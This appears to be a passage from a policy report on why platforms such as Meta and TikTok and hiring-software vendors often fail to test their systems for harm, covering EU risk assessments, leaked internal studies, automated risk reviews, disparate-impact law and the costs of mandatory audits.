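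Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, accept that the lack of fixed guidelines may at first have helped uncover problems that a rigid format would have missed. But they argue that the Commission has now seen enough reports to set a common structure, which would let people compare companies.

TikTok's 2025 assessment included more statistics than its 2024 one, but Chapman and Steinberg found most of them impossible to interpret. The Commission has begun to penalise vague assessments, which should give companies a reason to write better ones.

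Repeating a risk assessment every year doesn't by itself reduce the risk. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta identified scam adverts as a risk in its first four yearly assessments, but the risk stayed largely unchanged.

AlgorithmWatch's *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024) warned that the system might take a few years or many to work well, or might never do so. Evidence since then suggests that how well it works depends more on enforcement than on how long it has existed. The Commission's investigators can compare an assessment with internal data, but the public still gets mostly description. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, a 2026 critique of the Board's first report, urges the Board to examine companies' assessments critically and use independent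 research, because an overview of what companies wrote will have the same gaps as the assessments.

### What would make a report checkable

In TikTok's assessment, a useful entry on its software for spreading out similar videos might state (with invented numbers) that 4% of 13- to 15-year-olds in the EU saw more than 10 videos about sadness in a run of 100 during March. The entry would also give the figure for a random group without the software, say 9%, and the figure from a year earlier, say 5%. A reader could then tell how common the problem was, how much the software helped and whether the problem was shrinking.

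TikTok would also have to explain which videos it counted, how many people were in each group and how long the test lasted. Outsiders couldn't easily verify the 4%, because they can't see a representative sample of teenagers' feeds. So TikTok should also publish the scripts and results from its own scripted accounts, so that researchers can run the same scripts and check whether they get similar recommendations.

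The company could test a break reminder by offering it to a random half of teenagers and reporting how much less they used the app than the other half. Counting only those who turned it on would mislead, since they may have already wanted to cut down.

If a platform recommends accounts, its report should give the share of harmful contacts that began with a recommendation. Meta apparently had such a figure. According to an internal document cited by Chapman and Steinberg, 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors on Facebook came from "People You May Know". In its public assessment, Meta acknowledges only that the feature could lead to such connections.

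Each report should also list the changes the company considered assessing before release, with the assessment date, the release date and the reason for any decision not to assess. Outsiders currently can't tell whether a company assessed 50 new ranking models in a year or none.

Publishing exact ranking rules could reveal trade secrets or help spammers, as companies might object, but they could give those rules to regulators and auditors in confidence. Publishing how many 14-year-olds turned on a sleep reminder seems much less likely to help spammers.

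## Why is testing before release often missing or without effect?

Pre-release testing can fail in three ways, and a remedy for one may not fix the others. For example, Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use its optional break reminder, then released it anyway. A legal duty to test the reminder would have changed nothing, because Meta had already predicted the result.

Sometimes nobody runs a test. Facebook ran a scripted test account in Kerala in 2019, but there is no sign that it had run one in Burmese before the 2017 massacres in Myanmar.

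Sometimes a company runs a test that can't find the harm. A vendor that checks its tool at a cutoff of 60 won't see the gap that appears when a customer sets the cutoff at 80. An A/B test on Facebook users would have missed the change in what Polish politicians posted.

Sometimes a test finds harm and the company keeps running the system anyway. Meta's staff discovered in 2019 that Instagram was recommending teenagers to groomers. According to internal documents quoted by plaintiffs, Instagram was still recommending groomers to teenagers in 2023.

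The public record probably exaggerates how often companies ignore bad test results, compared with how often they never test at all. Most of the record comes from leaks and lawsuits, which can expose documents about a test that found harm, while a company that never tested has no such documents.

### Safety changes that cost money

The best evidence that money matters is a 2020 note in which Anna Stepanov reported that Facebook wouldn't extend a successful fix for false content if it reduced engagement by much.

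Safety changes can be especially expensive when the people at risk are the heaviest users. Chapman and Steinberg report that internal studies at Meta and TikTok each appear to have put millions of American minors in categories such as "objectively harmful usage" or "problematic use". Suppose a tenth of an app's teenagers use it for four hours a day and the rest for one hour. The heavy users would then account for 31% of teenagers' time on the app. A tool that halved their use would cut that total time by 15%, three times the loss TikTok reportedly allowed from its screen-time tools.

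Some safety changes cost almost nothing. When Facebook finally stopped counting the angry reaction in ranking posts, its users stayed as active as before. So money can't explain every delay, and a company that assumes a fix will be expensive may be wrong.

Financial incentives are different in hiring, where the vendor's customer is the employer. An employer whose tool wrongly rejects a good payroll clerk usually hires another good one. The rejected applicant bears nearly all of the harm and has no say in which software the employer buys.

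One proposed remedy is to give somebody who isn't judged on growth the power to delay a release. Meta had a similar arrangement for years, in which its risk assessors had to approve updates before they went out to billions of users, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). Instagram kept recommending suspected groomers to children during those years. An internal veto evidently wasn't enough to prevent this, perhaps because the reviewers never examined those recommendations, or perhaps because they approved them.

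A regulator's power to stop a feature has worked better, though the evidence is a single case. TikTok suspended its Lite rewards in the EU two days after the European Commission threatened to suspend them.

### Findings that can end up in court

A company that tests for harm creates evidence that it knew about the harm. Lawyers for American school districts have emphasized one such test, a 2020 study that Meta called Project Mercury.

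Meta's researchers and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happens when people stop using Facebook. According to internal documents quoted in The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and did not publish the findings. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that Meta declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. Staff privately assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid.

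Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that it has worked diligently to make its products safer.

Studies in which people quit Facebook have a real flaw, because the participants know that they have quit. If they have read that Facebook makes people miserable, they may expect to feel better and say that they do. Drug trials solve this problem with a placebo, but there is no placebo for quitting Facebook. Researchers can still improve on a simple survey, for example by asking people beforehand what they expect or by measuring how long they sleep. A company that doubted the result and wanted to know the truth could have run such a study next.

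Meta hasn't suppressed every result like this one. It cooperated with Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues on a large experiment in which people left Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election. The researchers published that study, which has the same flaw and also found that people felt better, though only slightly.

Project Mercury is also better evidence that Meta worried about its reputation than that it feared lawsuits, because the study dates from 2020, before the current wave of litigation over children's mental health. The filings are allegations, and the plaintiffs chose which documents to quote.

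More recent accounts from staff do involve lawyers. Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had researched Meta's virtual reality products, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company's lawyers had restricted research into harm to children. Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said it had approved nearly 180 studies since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety and wellbeing. That total rules out a general ban on such research, but it doesn't show which studies the lawyers turned down or altered. Virtual reality headsets also aren't recommendation systems, though Meta makes both.

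In hiring, fear of lawsuits seems to affect who sees test results more than whether companies test at all. Workday tests its products under its lawyers' direction, and a judge let it withhold the results from Derek Mobley, who sued the company.

The law could protect good-faith testing by letting a company keep its results secret, as Workday did, or by lowering the penalty for a company that discloses its results and fixes what it finds. US lending law takes the first approach. Since the 1990s, lenders that test themselves for discrimination have been able to keep the results out of court, but only if they act to correct any likely violation. The protection covers tests that create new evidence, such as sending in matched pairs of borrowers, but not analyses of existing loan files. It is hard to judge how well this has worked, because the results are secret. California's hiring regulations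 reward testing without keeping the results secret, but they have been in force only since October 2025.

### The model in one place and the results in another

In hiring, the vendor has the model and the employer has the results, so neither can easily run a full test alone. This division makes good testing harder, but it isn't the main reason for poor testing, because a company with everything it needs may still not run a test, or may ignore the result. Meta builds the model, runs the service, holds the data and can survey the users, and it still released features that put children in contact with suspected groomers.

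Contracts could solve much of the problem. An employer could refuse to buy a tool unless the vendor lets an auditor run applications through it, and a vendor could ask customers for performance ratings with the names removed. Neither has much reason to do so if it expects the other to be blamed.

In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights regulator adopted rules that explain how automated application tools and facial analysis software can have a disparate impact, according to the announcement reposted by Insider NJ as *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules*. An employer may be liable for a tool it didn't build, even if it took reasonable steps to comply, as the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor explains. This is harsh on a small employer that trusted its vendor, but it gives every employer in the state a reason to demand the vendor's test results before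 buying. *Mobley v. Workday* gives vendors a reason to run those tests.

Giving auditors access to the model and the data would help more directly, but only if they use it. New York's consumer agency missed most of the potential violations that the state Comptroller found at the same companies.

### Missing data, and good reasons for not collecting it

To compare how a tool treats disabled and non-disabled applicants, testers need to know who is disabled. US law generally forbids employers to ask about disability before they make a job offer, and European data protection law restricts the use of information about race and health. These rules exist because employers have used such information to turn people away. Many applicants fear this too and leave the questions blank.

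The US government is also about to collect less workforce data. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the reports in which employers state the race and sex of their workers. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026) reports that the agency voted 2–1 in December to end the collection. The agency had used the data for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. The reports count employees, not applicants, so nobody could calculate a screening tool's impact ratio from them, but they could suggest which employers deserved a closer look.

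A company can't blame missing data or privacy law for skipping tests that don't require real people to disclose anything. For example, a hiring vendor can submit matched résumés with and without a year of medical leave, and a platform can run a scripted account that claims to be 14.

When a company does need real people's details, it can collect them in a way that protects each person. Survey researchers have used one such method, randomised response, since the 1960s. Suppose an employer in a country that allows the question wants to know how its tool treats disabled applicants. Each applicant tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully whether they are disabled. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A "yes" then reveals little about any one person, but if d is the share of applicants who are disabled,

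share answering yes = 0.5d + 0.25

Say 10,000 people apply and 29% answer yes. Then d is 8%, so about 800 applicants are disabled. If 27% of the 2,000 people who advanced answered yes, 4% of them are disabled, or about 80 people. The tool advanced 10% of disabled applicants and 21% of the others, a ratio of 0.48.

This method adds a lot of noise. With 2,000 people advancing, the 4% could easily be anything from 0% to 8%, so this employer couldn't rule out that the tool treats both groups alike. With 200,000, the range would shrink to less than half a percentage point either way. The method might therefore work for a large vendor, but not for a firm hiring one payroll clerk.

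A company can also estimate race from other information, as Meta agreed to do when it settled the Justice Department's case over housing adverts. New York forbids auditors of hiring systems to do this. Estimates are often wrong about individuals, but they can be good enough to find a large gap between groups.

### No agreed measure or pass mark

An employer may not know which test its hiring system should pass, because equal selection rates, equal error rates and equally reliable scores usually can't all hold at once. For recommendation systems, no authority has decided how many sad videos in a row are too many for a 14-year-old.

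The official US guidance on hiring tests was never easy to follow. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the guidance's process for validating hiring criteria "incomprehensible", according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). But employers will have even less guidance once the EEOC's rescission takes effect.

Disagreement about hard cases doesn't excuse a failure to test the easy ones. Nobody defends recommending a child's account to a man whom Instagram has banned for grooming. A screening tool is broken by any standard if it ranks an applicant higher after the applicant loses a required qualification. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the Civil Rights Act already provides the right question for any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" An employer can try to answer that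 without a pass mark. But Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, also warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

If every vendor had to test its product on the same 5,000 résumés, employers could compare how well the products recognise a better applicant. Castleman and colleagues ran this kind of test on nine language models and found large differences, so the method can separate good tools from bad ones. It is less clear whether the results would change what vendors sell.

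Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when they trained the old bias towards White names out of later models. If they're right, well-known tests do influence developers, but developers may fix the bias those tests measure and create a new one in the opposite direction. Vendors could also train their tools on a public test set, so whoever runs it should keep some of the résumés secret and replace them regularly.

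### Speed, and Meta's automated reviews

Meta used to have people assess the risks of almost every new feature. In May 2025, Allyn and Bond, who had seen internal documents describing a new process, reported that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then verifies that it has met these requirements and launches. People no longer review projects by default, but they do if a project involves new risks or the team wants more advice.

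Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and aren't rewarded for acting like them. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit them. But the documents suggested broader plans, since the company was considering automating reviews of youth risk, AI safety, violent content and falsehoods.

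Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the report in an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals (*Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*). "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said that people write down decisions in advance and software applies them. For example, a new product might have to follow a standard set of rules on deleting data. He also confirmed that teams would fill in a questionnaire and get an instant decision, and said that people would handle anything the software flagged.

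The two accounts differ less than they seem to. If people write the rules and software applies them, each side can describe the process in its own way. Either way, the process can catch a harm only if the people writing the rules anticipated it. After 2019, somebody at Meta could have written a rule that every new account recommender must be tested with groomers' accounts. In 2018 nobody would have thought of that danger, so a questionnaire would not have covered it.

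In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for products, explained the cuts by saying that technology could now handle routine processes. *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (The Week, 2025) reports that more than 100 people lost their jobs and that AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later. People would still review "high or novel risk" products before release.

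Auditing updates after release is a weak safeguard if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose a company makes 5,000 updates a year, 50 of them dangerous, and its software sends 45 of those to human reviewers but approves the other five. If auditors check a random 5% of the updates that the software approved, they will find a dangerous one about once every four years. They could do better by concentrating on features that affect children, but any dangerous update they find will already have reached users.

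There is also a decent case for automating reviews. Instagram alone launches more than 500 ranking models a year, and a tired reviewer may check the 400th less thoroughly than an automated rule would. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that automated systems could reduce duplicated work if people kept a check on them. The worst failures in this field happened while people did the reviews. To settle the argument, Meta would have to disclose how many dangerous changes each process let through.

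Frequent releases don't have to prevent testing, because the tests can be automated. Software could test each new ranking model overnight with scripted teenage accounts and block the release if those accounts are shown too much self-harm content. Kuaishou, the Chinese video company, already uses software to decide which changes are ready for release, so an automatic check is practical at this scale, but it would protect users only if it measured harm to them.

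Regulation appears to have limited Meta's changes in the EU. An internal announcement said that decisions about products and data in the EU would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. This suggests EU law affected how Meta organised its reviews, but it isn't evidence that Europeans get safer feeds.

### Weaker enforcement in the United States

An employer has less reason to look for discrimination if it doesn't expect anyone to act on what it finds. Since 2025 the US government has been withdrawing from disparate impact, the legal theory behind most complaints about screening tools.

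In April 2025, President Trump ordered all agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws to the extent that they include disparate impact, as quoted in JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. That September, the EEOC announced it would end its investigations of disparate-impact cases, according to a letter to the agency's chair from Representative Bobby Scott, a Democrat. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

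The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on 9 June 2026. The Justice Department announced the opinion the same day and said it helped to implement Trump's order.

The opinion would give employers an easier defence and make it harder for applicants to bring a case. Applicants would have to show from the start that a particular practice had caused the gap. The Office of Legal Counsel takes this requirement from a 1989 Supreme Court decision about an Alaskan salmon cannery, where most of the cannery workers were non-white and most workers in other jobs were white. The Court ruled that this contrast was not enough, because an employer that could be sued over raw statistics might resort to quotas. Congress overturned part of that decision in 1991 but kept the requirement to identify the cause.

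It makes sense to require applicants to prove what caused a gap in who gets hired, since the gap may only reflect who applied. Software should make the cause easier to prove, because a tester can run the same applications through a tool with one feature on and then off. But only the vendor or the employer can run this test, and applicants would have to prove the cause before a court had given them access to the tool.

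The office also believes that disparate impact should cover only practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) objects that this contradicts decades of court rulings and Title VII itself. The standard is particularly awkward for software. Nobody at Amazon seems to have wanted its résumé scorer to mark down résumés that mentioned women's chess clubs, so a law aimed only at intentional discrimination would hardly cover it.

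A group of former EEOC leaders, including Burrows, called the opinion "legally flawed" and said it "risks misleading employers", according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. Even so, CBS News expects the opinion to make it harder for people who complain to the EEOC to succeed.

In August the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate impact cases. It argued that they exceed its authority and effectively force companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The decision shouldn't affect the ACLU's complaint about Aon's personality test, because it accuses Aon of misleading its customers.

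Some states have moved the other way. New York wrote disparate impact into its human rights law in December 2025. Employers there can defend a practice only if it relates to the job and meets a business need that no less discriminatory alternative could meet, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Adds Explicit Disparate Impact Claim to Job Bias Law* (2025). New Jersey adopted disparate impact rules the same month. Both states acted six months before the June opinion, and the New Jersey Attorney General's Office had proposed its rules in 2024, before Trump's order, with automated hiring tools already included. Trump's order also told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws of this kind, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), so the states may have to defend them in court.

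A small calculation shows why enforcement matters to an employer that cares only about money. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that its tool has an unlawful gap, which would cost $50,000 to fix. A test that would find the gap costs $20,000. If the gap stays, the employer has a probability s of losing a $5 million lawsuit. Testing pays if

0.2 × (s × 5,000,000 − 50,000) > 20,000

which is true when s is above 3%. If the employer puts its chance of losing at 5%, it will test. If a change in policy lowers that to 2%, it won't, although the tool is the same and so are the applicants. (All of these numbers are invented.) Bloomberg Government reported that the opinion could complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for this kind of bias.

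Weak enforcement since 2025 can't explain earlier failures. Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, and most New York employers posted no audit in 2023, when the EEOC still supported disparate impact. Disparate impact law also has almost nothing to do with how a feed affects teenagers.

State laws and private lawsuits can replace some of the lost federal enforcement, but lawsuits are slow, as Mobley's has been. New York City's experience suggests that states that pass testing laws also need to pay inspectors instead of waiting for complaints.

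### The case against mandatory testing

Bias audits would cost small firms the most per hire. If an audit costs $20,000, an employer that hires 1,000 people a year with the tool pays $20 per hire, and one that hires five pays $4,000. The small firm also learns less, because with 40 applicants even a fair tool will often fail the four-fifths rule by chance. Making vendors do the testing, as the EU's AI Act does, spreads the cost over all their customers. The vendor's test won't cover each employer's own cutoff and questions, so large employers should still have to check those.

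A required test can also give false reassurance. Suppose 30 out of 100 screening tools treat some group unfairly, and the test catches half of them and fails no fair ones. Then 85 tools pass, and 15 of those, or 18%, are unfair. That is an improvement on the original 30%, but an employer that reads "passed" as "unbiased" may stop looking for problems, and the vendor now has a certificate to show in court. Auditors should therefore report what they measured and on whom, and nobody should call the result a pass.

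The most serious objection is that employers might go back to relying on people. Kline, Rose and Walters found a penalty for distinctively Black names among large employers. It was about the same size as the one Gao and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, and none of the later models had a significant penalty. The experiments aren't directly comparable, and a model isn't a finished product. But if a testing law makes software expensive and doesn't cover human judgment, it could push employers towards a method that is no fairer and much harder to test.

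The solution is to apply the same requirement to hiring programs and human recruiters. An employer can count how many men and women advance whether a program or a recruiter makes the choice, but New York's law covers only programs. A law that required large employers to report selection rates at each stage of hiring would give them no reason to avoid testing by using a recruiter instead of a program. But it would cost more and require the kind of data that the EEOC has just voted to stop collecting.

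Delaying a new feed-ranking model creates a similar problem, because it usually leaves the old model in place, which may be worse. Chronological feeds aren't harmless either. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook, they showed people more content from untrustworthy sources. Requiring a month of testing before every change would also delay protective changes, such as one that stops Instagram from recommending children to suspected groomers. A sensible rule would let platforms make protective changes immediately and test them afterwards, and would require a waiting period only for changes meant to increase engagement.
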